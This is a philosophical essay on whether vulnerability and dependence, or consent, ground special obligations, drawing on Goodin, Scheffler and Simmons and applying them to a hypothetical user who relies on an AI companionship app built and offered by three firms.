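# Vulnerability and dependence as sources of special responsibility

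## What special obligations are, and why dependence might create them

A special obligation is a duty that a person owes to particular people because of some relation to them. Parents owe their own children food, shelter and attention that they do not owe to children in general. Someone who has promised to drive a neighbour to hospital owes the lift to that neighbour. Most people accept that such duties exist, but philosophers disagree about where they come from. One long tradition holds that people take them on by consent, as they do when they make a promise. A rival view holds that some of them arise because one person is vulnerable to or dependent on another, whether or not anybody agreed to them. The political philosopher Robert Goodin gave this view its best-known statement in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), and feminist philosophers and bioethicists have since developed and disputed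 it.

Goodin (1985) points out in *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities* that people make voluntary commitments to few others, while their choices can hurt many more. If vulnerability creates duties, a person may have special obligations to far more people than they have made promises to. They can also come to owe a burdensome duty without having done anything to invite it.

### Duties to everyone and duties to someone

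Philosophers contrast special obligations with natural duties, which everyone owes to everyone, such as the duties to avoid injuring others and to help someone in danger when one can. Samuel Scheffler's lecture *Families, Nations and Strangers* (1994) makes the same distinction between "special" and "general" duties.

A woman with a phone who sees a cyclist lying in the road after an accident ought to call an ambulance. In one sense she owes the call only to this cyclist, but it is still a natural duty, one that everyone owes to everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* explains why with a similar case, in which a man in a bar knows that somebody has poisoned the drink of the woman on the next stool. His seat and his knowledge mean that only he can warn her, but he must do so because she is a person and the drink would harm her. Anyone else who sat there and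 knew about the poison would have the same duty.

A promise works differently. Suppose a man at a bar has promised to remind his companion, whenever she starts to drink, that she has given up alcohol for Lent. A stranger two stools along might also know this and be just as able to speak up, but the stranger has no duty to remind her. Without the promise, the man wouldn't have that duty either.

The test in both cases is whether the reason to act would remain if someone else were in the same place, with the same knowledge and means. The encyclopedia uses this test to define a reason as *agent-neutral* if anyone else in a position to act on it would necessarily have it too, and as *agent-relative* otherwise. For example, Peter can buy a friend a dinner that she will enjoy. Her enjoyment gives him a reason to do so, and it gives the same reason to Paul, who has never met her but could also pay.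 The friendship gives Peter a further reason that Paul lacks.

Doctors have both special obligations and general duties. A doctor owes her own patient a call about a worrying blood test. An equally able colleague who could read the same result does not owe the patient that call unless he is covering her patients. If the same doctor is the only person on a flight who can resuscitate a passenger, she has the general duty of a passer-by to help, though she is better trained.

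People feel surest about special obligations in the case of parents, but even here the content of the duty needs careful description. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher David Archard distinguishes an obligation to ensure that someone acts as a parent to a child from a responsibility to act as the parent oneself. On his view, those who cause a child to exist have the obligation, and they can meet it by finding good adoptive parents. So a person can owe protection to someone in particular without having to provide all of it personally.

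The two sorts of duty are harder to separate than these cases suggest. Having made a promise counts as part of one's relationship to the promisee, while being the only person within reach of someone apparently does not count as a relationship to them. According to the encyclopedia, anyone who believes in irreducibly special obligations has to explain why. This is especially hard for duties that rest on vulnerability, because being able to hurt or help somebody looks like a fact about one's position, much like the seat at the bar.

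For that reason the encyclopedia classes Goodin among the *reductionists*, who hold that every special obligation is an application of some general one, in his case an obligation to protect the vulnerable. *Non-reductionists* reply that friendship itself creates duties between friends. The two sides disagree about whether a principle that binds everybody explains such duties. On either account, a mother has a duty to her son in particular because of her relation to him, and a duty of that kind can count as special in the broad sense.

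Special obligations also worry people outside the relationship. If a father spends money on his daughter's piano lessons that would have paid for a stranger's medicine, she benefits from her luck in having him as a father, which looks morally arbitrary. Scheffler calls this the distributive objection. One reply, which the encyclopedia takes from W. D. Ross, is that the father owes strangers as much as he did before and owes his daughter something extra. This is a fair answer to the charge that he neglects his duties to strangers, but his daughter still ends up with more, and a critic who cares about that will want a better reason for it than the fact that she is his daughter.

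### Vulnerable to whom, and to what

In ordinary speech, "vulnerable" usually describes someone frail, very young or poor. Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why Bioethics Needs a Concept of Vulnerability*, record a common definition of this kind, on which a vulnerable person is at increased risk of harm or less able than others to protect herself from it. Other writers apply the word, which comes from the Latin *vulnus*, a wound, to everybody. Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds (2014) explain in their edited collection *Vulnerability* that these writers regard openness to injury, illness and grief as part of having a human body and a social life.

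Both usages are useful, but neither identifies who ought to act. We can know that an old man is vulnerable, or that all of us are, without knowing whose job it is to look after him.

Goodin treats vulnerability as a relation between a person and a particular agent who could cause or prevent harm to that person's interests. A full description of it has to include who is vulnerable, to whom, and to what harm. *The Vulnerability Principle*, an online essay on Goodin's book, quotes his view that one is always vulnerable "to particular agents with respect to particular sorts of threats".

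A woman with a weak heart who rents a flat is vulnerable to her landlord with respect to cold, since he controls the boiler, and to her pharmacist with respect to a wrong dose. Neither of them can do much to her reputation, but her sister, who knows a secret, could ruin it. It is therefore more useful to ask to whom she is vulnerable, and with respect to what, than simply whether she is vulnerable. That question has several answers, which point to different people.

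The definition covers omissions as well as acts. The landlord can harm his tenant by switching off the heating, and he can harm her equally by ignoring a boiler that broke down on its own. The definition also requires an agent with some real choice. Goodin accepts that people are vulnerable to natural threats such as avalanches, but an obligation can fall only on an agent, such as the ranger who decides whether to close the path.

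Vulnerability also comes in degrees and is often mutual. A patient is vulnerable to her surgeon, for example, but she could also harm the surgeon by making a false complaint. On accounts like Goodin's, some people are especially vulnerable because they have less capacity or power to protect their interests than the agents who could damage them.

### Dependence

Dependence is narrower than vulnerability. A person depends on an agent when she relies on it for something she needs and cannot easily get elsewhere. A pedestrian on a crossing is gravely vulnerable to the driver of an approaching car, but she does not depend on him, because she would have been no worse off if he had stayed at home. A man who needs dialysis three times a week does depend on his clinic, because he would be much worse off if it closed. *The Vulnerability Principle* quotes a related observation from Goodin that when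 we call people helpless or dependent, we have in mind harm that would come through what others fail to do.

In her chapter of *Vulnerability*, Susan Dodds defines dependence as vulnerability that requires the support of a specific person or a few specific people. Everyone is vulnerable to ageing, she notes, but many octogenarians manage without anyone's care. Her other example is a tenant who lives alone and is vulnerable to homelessness after losing her job. Insurance or public housing may support her, so that she need not rely on anyone in particular. If she is ineligible for that support, she may have to depend on specific individuals to house her or to argue her case with the authorities, even though she herself is no different.

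Dodds makes the same point about physical impairment. A man with limited mobility may live and work without any particular person's help if he has accessible buses and a well-designed office. Without them, he may need help every day. Dodds also distinguishes physical, cognitive, emotional, social and legal dependence, and adds a further kind in which people rely on others to develop their own capacity for autonomy. A person can be dependent in all of these ways, as an infant is, or in just one, as a healthy adult might be.

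Dodds uses "dependence" only for reliance on the care of specific individuals. This suits her work on care, but it would rule out by definition any dependence on a hospital, a bank or a software company. A wider sense, which includes dependence on organisations, is more useful for asking what organisations owe.

Goodin (1985) draws two more distinctions in *Self-Reliance Versus the Welfare State*. The first is between relying on assistance and merely receiving it. Someone may accept a small monthly payment for years without arranging her life around it, while someone else may be unable to pay the rent the first month it fails to arrive. The second is between help that the helper may give or withhold at discretion and help to which the recipient has a right. Goodin argues that families necessarily have discretion over what they give, while officials who administer welfare rights need not have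 it. He therefore thinks relying on family is morally more objectionable, even where reliance on the state would be equally heavy. One can doubt this conclusion, since many people would rather ask a brother for help than a government office, and still accept that how much a person depends on a helper is a separate question from how free the helper is to withhold help.

### Two answers

*Voluntarism* is the view that people acquire special obligations only through their own voluntary acts, such as making a promise or a contract. Broader versions also count a course of conduct that amounts to a commitment. On this view, someone who has done nothing like this owes other people only what she owes everyone.

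According to Goodin's *vulnerability model*, special obligations come from other people's vulnerability to one's choices. If Ann's interests depend on what Ben does, Ben has a *protective duty*, meaning a duty to prevent harm that his acts or omissions expose her to, whether or not he agreed to take on the duty.

The two views often imply the same obligation. The doctor accepted her patient, and the patient cannot interpret the blood test without her. The views are easier to tell apart when either agreement or dependence is missing. An adult son never agreed to be his mother's son, but she may now be unable to dress without him. A man who promised to bring the wine to a dinner seems bound to bring it, though nobody would suffer much if he forgot.

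### Mara and the three firms

In a hypothetical case, Mara has talked to an advice and companionship app every day for a year. She has told it things she tells nobody else, and she now consults it before most decisions. She accepted the terms of service. Firm A, the *model developer*, trained and can change the AI model that produces the app's replies. Firm B, the *application builder*, turned the model into a product with its own instructions, persona and features. Health insurer C, the *deployer*, offers the app to its members, including Mara.

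She is vulnerable to each of them in a different way. Firm A can retrain or retire the model, and the advice she is used to may change overnight. Firm B can rewrite the persona, and its design of the product determines much of what happens to her confidences. C can drop the app from its benefits and leave her without it. It is harder to say whether she *depends* on any of them. She could easily find advice elsewhere, but she could not quickly pass on a year of confidences to a friend or a competing app. Still, she might manage without the app better than she expects.

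All three firms owe Mara at least what anyone owes a stranger, so they may not deliberately injure her. It is unclear whether any of them must also look out for her because she has come to rely on what they provide. Her acceptance of the terms does not settle this even for a voluntarist, who holds that a firm is bound by its own commitments, because her acceptance is evidence of what she committed to. Her vulnerability does not settle it quickly either, because the power to harm her is spread across three organisations, and possibly nobody at any of them has ever thought about her. She talks to a computer program, and whether a program can owe anybody anything is disputed.

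Suppose Mara asks the app about something important, gets bad advice and follows it. Who, if anyone, owed her protection?

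## Goodin's argument that vulnerability grounds special obligations

In *Protecting the Vulnerable*, Goodin starts from duties that almost everybody accepts, such as those of parents and doctors. He asks what explains them, then looks for the same explanation in cases where people are less used to seeing a duty. *The Vulnerability Principle* states his conclusion that moral agents acquire special responsibilities to protect other people's interests to the extent that those people are "specially vulnerable or in some way dependent on their choices and actions".

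*The Vulnerability Principle* adds to Goodin's account of who is vulnerable, to whom and to what by including the feature of the agent's position that gives her power over the outcome, such as skill, knowledge, money or authority. If a patient's ventilator stops, and the nurse can restart it but the patient's visiting nephew can't, the nurse has to restart it, while the nephew only has to shout for her. Goodin stresses the agent's side of the relation too, writing that what puts the duty on you in particular is "your special ability to help".

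*The Vulnerability Principle* takes "specially vulnerable" to mean under actual threat. A child floundering in a lake is specially vulnerable, and a child walking along the shore isn't, though both could drown. This definition suits rescues, but it is too narrow for parents, who owe steady care even to a baby who is warm, fed and in no danger. It seems better to also count a threat that would arise if the agent did nothing.

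### The familiar cases

Goodin can admit that people often consent to their special obligations, but he needs to show that their consent doesn't explain what the obligations require or why they bind. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism*, an essay in the same online series, quotes his claim that protective responsibilities "both precede and constrain any bargain between the parties".

Promises and contracts come first in Goodin's book, and they are the hardest cases for him. He quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that a person who makes a promise voluntarily takes on an obligation and gives the other party a right. On the vulnerability model, a promise matters because of what it leads the other person to do. If a neighbour promises a woman a lift to hospital, she stops looking for another way to get there and becomes vulnerable to his failing her. This explains why it is worse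 for him to cancel an hour before the appointment than a week before, when she could still book a taxi, even though he made the same promise in both cases.

Promises that nobody relies on, such as a promise to a dying man to visit his grave, are harder for Goodin to explain. He could answer that promising is a useful practice and that breaking any promise weakens it. That may be true, but the obligation to visit would then rest on the value of the practice rather than on the dying man's own vulnerability.

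Professionals and their clients also make agreements, but the agreements have some odd features. *Professional Responsibilities* lists three that Goodin thinks a contract alone cannot explain:

- The terms mostly follow a standard form, and the two parties have little freedom to negotiate their own.
- Professionals may choose whom they serve, but in an emergency they must respond to anyone who asks.
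- A professional can't easily end the arrangement. A therapist, for example, has to give notice and allow the client time to find someone else.

Goodin explains all three by the client's unequal dependence. She needs something basic, such as her health or her legal status, and she lacks the knowledge to get it for herself. The professional can also usually find another client more easily than the client can find another professional.

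A voluntarist might reply that a doctor consents to all this when she joins the profession. Perhaps she does, but patients' dependence is still a good explanation of why the profession has these rules and not others. Her patients' vulnerability may therefore explain what her duty requires, even if she has that duty because she consented to it.

Parents and children are Goodin's clearest case. Human infants are helpless for longer than the young of almost any other species, so somebody must look after them. He says it is up to society to decide who does, and it will usually be the biological parents. But *Parental Responsibility* quotes his view that, whoever it is, the responsibilities "flow fundamentally from the child's special vulnerabilities". This fits the way the duties change. Parents have to get up at night for a newborn but not for a healthy fifteen-year-old, though they never agreed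 to a schedule of duties. A parent can also leave the child with a babysitter, but has to make sure that the babysitter is competent.

However, a baby is vulnerable to any adult who happens to be nearby, so her vulnerability alone can't explain why her parents in particular are responsible for her. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* makes the more general point that the vulnerability of a class of people may explain why somebody should protect them without explaining why a particular agent must protect a particular individual.

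Goodin treats marriage similarly. Couples consent to it, but their vows contain few of the definite terms and penalties of a contract. Spouses put themselves in each other's power emotionally and financially, as do unmarried couples who have lived together for twenty years.

Friends seldom make each other explicit promises, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, so promises provide little basis for explaining their obligations to each other. Vulnerability provides a stronger basis, because friends confide in each other and count on each other, and so can hurt each other in ways that strangers can't. The encyclopedia quotes John Stuart Mill, who thought few injuries greater than being let down by something on which people "habitually and with full assurance relied". That would explain why a friend should keep a secret or turn up at the hospital. It less clearly explains why he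 should be glad at her good news. Calling his indifference a harm to her would begin to stretch "harm" to cover anything a good friend wouldn't do.

When a stranger needs help, nobody has agreed beforehand to provide it. *The Stranger Ethic* describes an example that Goodin takes from the political theorist Richard Flathman, in which a badly injured man tells the only other person nearby, a stranger, to call an ambulance. She has to do it whether or not she consents. Goodin also discusses the ancient duty of hospitality to travellers. Travel was dangerous and there were few inns, so travellers depended on whoever opened the door. Now that travellers can pay for a room, most people no longer feel bound to take them in, though the duty seems to return when a storm strands somebody.

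The hospitality example is good evidence for Goodin. The householder consented to nothing in either period, yet what she owes has changed with the traveller's need for her help. His evidence is weaker for promises that nobody relies on and for the warmer side of friendship. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* concludes that he may overstate his case and that several sources, including consent and reciprocity, may together explain special obligations. This seems right about the cases, but vulnerability still explains a good deal in a mixed account.

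### From family and clients to foreigners and future people

Goodin uses familiar duties to argue for less familiar ones, a move he calls "ratcheting up" from accepted duties. If a father owes his son protection because the son is vulnerable to him, then he owes similar protection to anyone else who is vulnerable to him in the same way. It would be arbitrary to count vulnerability only within the family.

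Goodin applies this reasoning to the welfare state, foreign assistance, future generations and the natural environment. He holds that state welfare services are morally on a par with the help people give family and friends. A man whose only income is a disability payment depends on the officials who pay it, much as he might otherwise depend on his sister. A country with a vaccine stockpile can decide whether people in a poorer country die. People living two hundred years from now are vulnerable to how we store nuclear waste, and they can neither bargain with us nor retaliate. A voluntarist can say that we owe them the general duties owed to everyone, but can't base a special obligation on a promise, because nobody has made them one. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* notes that animals are in a similar position, because people can't make agreements with them.

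One can also reverse the argument. A mother may feel certain that she owes her daughter far more than she owes a sick child abroad. If she believes that a donation from her could save that child, she might conclude that vulnerability can't be the source of her duty to her daughter. Goodin's partial reply is that the two children don't depend on her equally. Her daughter relies on her for almost everything, while thousands of other people could make the donation. (Where many people could help only by acting together, Goodin gives the duty to the group.) But the daughter's priority then depends on facts that might change. If the other donors disappeared, the child abroad would have a much stronger claim on the mother, and people will disagree about whether to accept that implication or count it against the theory.

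### How strong the duty is

Goodin holds that the strength of the duty depends on how much the agent's choices can affect the other person's interests. The relevant factors are how important the interest is, how much the agent can do about it, and whether anyone else would help if she didn't. Murakami (2025), in *ロバート・グッディンの功利主義的責任論*, a Japanese study of Goodin's utilitarian theory of responsibility, reports that the 1985 book also assigns responsibility to the person best able to help when several people could carry out a rescue.

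Some invented numbers can illustrate how these factors work together, though Goodin gives no such formula. Suppose a swimmer is in trouble and her life counts for 100. We can then measure the strength of a person's duty by multiplying 100 by the difference he would make to her chance of survival.

| Who is on the beach | Chance if he or she goes in | Chance otherwise | Strength of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
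| Ben, alone | 80% | 0% | 80 |
| Ben, when Cora is certain to go in | 95% | 90% | 5 |
| Cora, when Ben is certain to go in | 95% | 80% | 15 |

If Ben is alone, nearly everything depends on him. If he could only throw a rope that gave her a 20% chance of survival, his duty would have a strength of 20. If the waves were carrying off her bag instead of her, and the bag counted for 1, his duty would fall below 1 even with an 80% chance of success. Once Cora is there and certain to go in, Ben adds little, and his duty drops from 80 to 5.

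The numbers also create a difficulty if Ben and Cora each assume that the other will go. Each then has a weak duty, and both may stay on the sand while the swimmer drowns. The rule about who is best able to help solves this, at least if they know which of them that is. Cora is the stronger swimmer, so she should go. Ben should watch, and if she walks away, his duty returns to 80. The presence of another capable person therefore reduces Ben's duty only while he has good reason to think that person will act.

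Mara's case has the same structure. The firm can have a duty to her without having promised her anything, and that duty would be stronger if she consulted the app about chest pain than if she asked it for recipes. It would also be stronger if the firm could easily prevent a bad answer, and if nobody else was likely to catch the mistake.

### How the dependence came about

Goodin holds that how someone came to be vulnerable makes no difference to whether others must protect her. A climber with a broken leg may have slipped on ice, ignored a warning sign, or been pushed by a companion. In every case, a walker who finds him must call for help, even though the walker had no part in the accident and even if the climber was foolish.

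This is convincing about the walker but less so about the companion, who surely owes the climber more than the walker does. Goodin can accept that the companion owes something besides help, such as an apology and compensation, as long as this further duty comes from the wrong he has done and not from the climber's present need.

A harder case is a man who quits his job so that his brother will have to support him. If only the brother can keep him from going hungry, the brother seems to have a duty that the man deliberately imposed on him. Goodin can say that the brother need only prevent serious harm, and may do so by helping the man find work. Even so, many people will think the man has weakened his claim to help. The philosopher Eva Kittay objects on behalf of the helper, who may have become responsible for someone only because others coerced her.

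### Is the duty special at all?

In Flathman's example, a woman calls an ambulance. Anyone else in her place would have had the same duty, so it looks like a natural duty that happened to fall on her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that physical nearness never matters in itself. Someone far away who could save a drowning man by pushing a button would have the same duty as a person on the bank, because both can help.

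If Goodin explains the duties of parents, doctors and friends by the same principle, those duties may turn out to be natural duties as well. The vulnerability model does allow for duties that only friends have in practice, because only a person whom Ann trusts can betray her trust, and a stranger can't be in that position without becoming her friend. But it ties those duties to the hurt that a friend could cause or prevent. A rich stranger, for example, might be able to give Ann money she needs more easily than her friend could. If friendship gives the friend a further reason to help, as it gave Peter one to buy the dinner, it is hard to see how Ann's vulnerability could supply that reason when she would be just as well off whoever gave her the money.

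### Special duties as assignments

Goodin (1988), in *What is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, gives an answer that accepts much of this. He begins with some awkward facts about the duties of states. People usually assume that a special relation entitles someone to better treatment, and in many ways citizens do get it, since their state protects them abroad and provides for their basic needs. But using law as a rough guide to settled moral principles, Goodin finds that a state may also treat its own citizens worse than foreigners:

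- It may tax citizens who live abroad, but not foreigners who live and earn abroad.
- It may generally conscript its citizens, but not foreigners, even those who live in the country.
- It may dam a river that lies wholly inside its borders and harm citizens downstream, but it may not do this to people across a border.
- It may cap what manufacturers owe citizens for the damage they do. The United States had limited the liability of nuclear operators to $560 million, and Goodin argues that the cap would not have bound Canadians if a reactor in Detroit had polluted Canada.

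If shared nationality simply made all our duties to each other stronger, this pattern would make no sense. Goodin concludes that these duties depend on something that usually but not always accompanies shared nationality, rather than on nationality itself.

Goodin proposes that special duties are a way of assigning general duties to particular agents. Murakami reports a three-step version by the legal philosopher Hirohide Takikawa: everyone has a responsibility to deal with some problem; people deal with it more effectively if they divide the work; so particular people acquire special responsibility for particular parts of it.

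A crowded beach shows why this might be so. Everyone there has a duty to help a drowning swimmer, but if two hundred people rush into the water they will get in each other's way, and if each waits for the others nobody will go. It is better to appoint lifeguards and give each a stretch of water. The lifeguard on the north side then has a duty to the swimmers there that an equally strong lifeguard on holiday doesn't have. States are supposed to work in the same way, each looking after the people assigned to it. No state is doing this for refugees, and Goodin holds that other states still have a duty to help them.

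This gives Goodin a better reply to the objection that the duty isn't special. The lifeguard on holiday may be just as close to the swimmer and just as strong as the one at work, but he doesn't have the same duty. It also fills the gap in the case of parents, because society assigns each child to somebody. But all of the assigned duty's moral force comes from the general duty it serves, as reductionists hold.

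One drawback of this answer is that assigned duties give way when they stop serving their purpose. Murakami gives the example of a doctor who owes her own patient the best treatment she can provide. After a disaster, when she has to sort the injured by urgency, she may have to leave that patient and treat others, because the general duty to save lives comes first. Most people accept this about doctors, but they are less ready to accept that a mother's duty to her own child can give way for the same reason.

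Goodin's argument also requires that responsibilities be assigned well. Assigning poor people to poor governments and rich people to rich ones divides the work badly. On his view, citizens of rich countries can't justify putting each other first by appealing to a system that fails so many people. He would probably welcome this conclusion, but it means that existing special duties depend on how well the arrangements behind them work.

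Assigned responsibility may be a greater problem for the appeal to vulnerability itself. Takikawa objects that Goodin never properly explains how it relates to his 1985 argument. If a lifeguard has a duty to rescue because someone assigned it to her, she has it even when a dozen other people could save the swimmer as easily. And a bystander to whom nobody assigned the duty may lack it even though the swimmer is vulnerable to him. Goodin himself thinks that when social workers and neighbours all overlook signs of child abuse, the social workers deserve more blame, even if the neighbours were better placed to foresee the harm, because finding abuse was the social workers' job.

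Murakami tries to reconcile the two theories using Goodin's 1998 paper on the responsibilities of public servants. There Goodin names two sources of special duties, voluntary undertakings and vulnerability, and says that a utilitarian can easily accept both. Murakami proposes that a good scheme for assigning duties will follow these sources and give the work to people who are able to do it. This makes the theories compatible but gives vulnerability a smaller role, since it now guides the assignment of duties, whereas in 1985 it was what made them binding. Murakami argues that a utilitarian would still need it because public rules that mention vulnerability help people understand what they owe one another. Goodin also seems to have conceded something to voluntarism by 1998, since he lists voluntary acts alongside vulnerability as a source of special duties.

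### The charge of consequentialism

Critics may suspect that this argument is a form of *consequentialism*. Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences, whoever benefits. They can allow a man to favour his friends, because people generally do more good by looking after those they know. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls obligations justified this way merely derivative. On the consequentialist view, if he could do slightly more good for a stranger, and nothing else were at stake, he ought to help the stranger. He also ought to support other people's friendships instead of keeping up his own if that would do more good.

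Goodin is openly sympathetic to utilitarianism. *What is so special about our fellow countrymen?* became a chapter of his book *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), and Murakami shows how closely his theory of responsibility depends on the utilitarianism of that book. The charge of utilitarianism is therefore largely correct about his later work, but less clearly correct about his 1985 principle. That principle requires agents to protect people from harm, not to maximise happiness, so a woman who could make her comfortable neighbour rich would have no duty to do so. One can also accept the principle without any further theory behind it, as *The Vulnerability Principle* does by treating it as basic rather than deriving it from the general good.

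Goodin's utilitarianism also does not require people to recalculate before every act. Murakami explains that Goodin is mainly interested in the public rules that officials should adopt, and wants these rules to protect basic interests such as health, money, food and shelter. A rule that let doctors drop a patient whenever someone slightly sicker came along would make it hard for any patient to rely on a doctor. Goodin therefore has good reason to want doctors to stay with their patients in ordinary circumstances, even when leaving would do a little more good.

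He has more trouble with an example from the eighteenth-century philosopher William Godwin, which he discusses in the 1988 article. Your house is on fire, and you can rescue either your mother or a visitor who is a great benefactor of the public. Godwin would save the benefactor, and asks what magic there is in the word "my". A theory of assigned duties can justify saving your mother if it is useful for people to take responsibility for their own parents. But it can't justify saving her simply because she is your mother, which non-reductionists think is the right reason.

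This objection has less force against the firms in Mara's case. Hardly anyone thinks that the relationship between an insurer and its members is valuable enough in itself to create duties. If the insurer must protect her because she depends on it, or because that is a sensible way to divide the work of protecting people, the explanation doesn't seem to leave out anything important. A voluntarist will still ask when the insurer agreed to this duty.

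## Consent as the rival source of obligation

Voluntarists base special obligations on consent because they think other people shouldn't be able to impose them on us. Suppose a woman drives an elderly neighbour to the supermarket one Saturday, and then does it again. He stops taking the bus, and within a few months he can't easily shop without her. If his dependence is enough to create a special obligation, he has imposed a weekly duty on her through his own choices, without her agreement.

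In *Families, Nations and Strangers*, Scheffler calls this the voluntarist objection and describes it as an objection on behalf of the person who supposedly has the duty. Relationships take time, money and effort, and a voluntarist thinks nobody should have to give them against her will.

Voluntarism is more plausible once it is clear how little it denies. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, virtually nobody applies it to all duties. The woman must still call an ambulance if her neighbour collapses. She can reject only the special claim he is supposed to have on her but not on anyone else with a car. Voluntarism also simply explains some cases that are awkward for other views. A daughter whose father beat her never agreed to look after him in old age, so a voluntarist doesn't need a special exception to explain why she has no duty to do it.

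The objection is weaker when applied to a company. Firm B, which built Mara's app, has no private life for her to take over, and it chose to sell something that people would use every day. But a small firm that sold a recipe app could reasonably object if its users gained a claim to medical advice by asking the app about chest pain.

### How much counts as agreeing

The strictest voluntarists recognise only explicit promises and contracts as sources of special obligation. These cover employment and marriage but very little else in private life. Hardly anyone has promised to be there for her best friend, and no infant has agreed to look after his parents later in return for their care. So this version of voluntarism leaves out the duties that friends and siblings owe each other and that adult children owe their parents.

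Other voluntarists look for *tacit consent*, which a person gives without saying or doing anything to express it. John Locke used this idea to explain why people have obligations to a government they never chose. He held that anyone who enjoys any part of its territory, even by travelling on a highway, tacitly consents to its authority. Tacit consent is no easier to find among friends. Two colleagues who start having lunch together may be close friends three years later, but there was never a moment when either was supposed to object. According to the encyclopedia, friendship is not well described as a contract, since friends care about each other for the other's own sake, and there is nothing like a contract, spoken or unspoken, between children and their parents.

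The broadest version counts any voluntary commitment as a source of obligation, including one that builds up through many small acts that would not matter individually. This fits the two colleagues well, because each could have stopped turning up for lunch. But it does not explain the duties of siblings, grown children and most citizens. Scheffler points out that people can neither enter nor leave some of these relationships by choice, and that many members of a nation or a religion do not remember joining.

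Parents' duties are harder to explain by consent. A voluntarist can say that a mother accepts her duties when she takes the baby home, but then a father who never accepted the child has none. If having sex counts as acceptance, voluntarism becomes hard to distinguish from the view that causing a child to exist creates the duty.

Scheffler concludes that voluntarists have to revise ordinary morality, rejecting some duties that most people recognise and giving an unfamiliar explanation of the rest. Voluntarists can accept this. They might reply that a son who dresses his frail mother usually does it out of love and doesn't need a duty as well. That is a good answer when the son loves his mother, but it gives voluntarists little to say to a son who is indifferent to her.

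### Mara's acceptance of the terms

Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, distinguishes consenting from promising. A person who promises mainly takes on a duty, whereas a person who consents mainly gives someone else permission to do what would otherwise be up to her, and then has a duty not to interfere. For example, a homeowner who consents to a builder knocking down her wall must not stop the work, but she hasn't agreed to build anything herself. Simmons holds that consent must be intentional, knowing and voluntary.

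He thinks tacit consent is real, and gives the example of a company chairman who announces at the end of a board meeting that the next one will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday. He asks for objections and nobody speaks. The members have consented and must come on Tuesday. Simmons treats silence as consent only under five conditions:

- The person knows that this is an occasion for giving or refusing consent.
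- She has a reasonable time in which to object and knows how to do it.
- She knows when that time ends.
- Objecting is reasonably easy.
- Objecting would not have extremely harmful consequences for her.

If the board members could object only by cutting off an arm, their silence would not count as consent. Locke's traveller meets almost none of the conditions for tacit consent, because nobody has asked him anything.

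Mara gave express consent when she tapped a button marked "I agree", so the conditions under which silence counts as consent don't apply. She still had to consent knowingly. She knew she was agreeing to something and could have guessed that it included storing her messages. It is less clear that she agreed to a clause on the eleventh page that lets the firm use them to develop other products. Similarly, a tenant who signs a lease without reading it has agreed to pay the rent, but has hardly agreed to a clause that lets the landlord use her car.

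Mara may also have tapped the button merely to get to the app. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, an online note, describes a similar case from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. A man walks into a park just to enjoy himself, past a notice that everyone who enters must follow certain rules. He doesn't intend to take on an obligation, so he seems not to consent on Simmons's definition. Raz's definition requires only that the person believe that the act will change someone else's rights or duties, that it will do so because the person acts with this belief, and that observers will understand it this way. Mara's tap probably meets Raz's definition, but whether it meets Simmons's depends on what she intended by it.

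The conditions under which silence counts as consent become relevant when the terms change. Suppose that after a year Firm B emails Mara new terms, which will apply in thirty days unless she closes her account. If she never opens the email, she hasn't consented. If she reads it, she knows what is at issue, how to object and by when, and closing an account is easy. But she would now lose a year of confidences and the adviser she consults before most decisions, whereas on her first day she could have refused and lost nothing. A user who would merely miss the app has still consented, because Simmons excludes only extreme losses. But the more Mara depends on the app, the less her silence can show that she agreed.

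Firm B might say that Mara agrees every time she opens the app. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, a summary of an earlier article, reports Simmons's warning against confusing consent with behaviour that only shows a person would consent if asked. Mara's daily use may well show that she would consent, but it isn't itself consent. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, defends the more lenient view that tacit consent is a reasonable but rebuttable presumption of actual consent. On this view, Firm B could presume that Mara had agreed unless she showed that she had never seen the new terms.

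### What the firms took on

A voluntarist thinks the firms' duty to protect Mara depends on their own commitments. In one way, these commitments are easier to establish than Mara's, because a firm that wrote the terms can't claim it didn't know what was in them.

Suppose the terms are a contract between Mara and Firm B. Firm B promises to keep her conversations private, states that the app doesn't give professional advice, and reserves the right to change or withdraw it. Insurer C has promised its members access until December. Firm A has a contract with Firm B and none with Mara. A voluntarist who recognises only promises and contracts would conclude that Firm B owes her privacy, that C owes her access until December, and that Firm A owes her only what it owes everybody. On this view, none of the three would have a special obligation to protect her from bad advice.

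Tacit consent adds little to this. Mara may tell the app every evening that she couldn't cope without it, but if nobody at Firm B reads her messages, nobody there knows there is anything to object to. She couldn't solve this by telling the head office in a letter that she would treat its silence as a promise to look after her. The chairman's question worked because the board members accepted that he could put a new date to them, and Mara can't gain a similar position by sending a letter.

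Firm B looks much more committed if a course of conduct counts as consent. Suppose it gave the app a warm persona, designed it to remember what Mara said and ask about it the next day, and charged a fee for each month she stayed. A man who tells his neighbour that he isn't a doctor, and then advises her about her tablets every week for a year, has surely taken some responsibility for his advice. Firm B's statement that the app doesn't give professional advice may protect it no better than the man's statement protects him. If it has in effect offered to act as her adviser, it may even have undertaken a fiduciary duty, a duty to use discretionary power over another's interests for that person's benefit.

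C did less, though its recommendation gave members some reason to think it had checked the app. Firm A never dealt with Mara, so its conduct is hard to read as a commitment to her.

The broadest voluntarism therefore implies nearly the same thing about Firm B as the vulnerability model. The two views still differ on the firm with the recipe app, which did nothing to encourage its users to ask about chest pain.

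### Obligations from relationships and roles

Scheffler later offered an alternative to both voluntarism and the vulnerability model, arguing that some relationships create responsibilities themselves. People have good reason to value certain relationships for their own sake, and valuing a relationship this way partly means seeing it as a source of special reasons to act for the other person. People therefore have good reason to see themselves as having special responsibilities. A woman who claimed to value her relationship with her brother, but saw no more reason to visit him in hospital than to visit the man in the next bed, would not really value it. The argument applies even though she didn't choose to be his sister.

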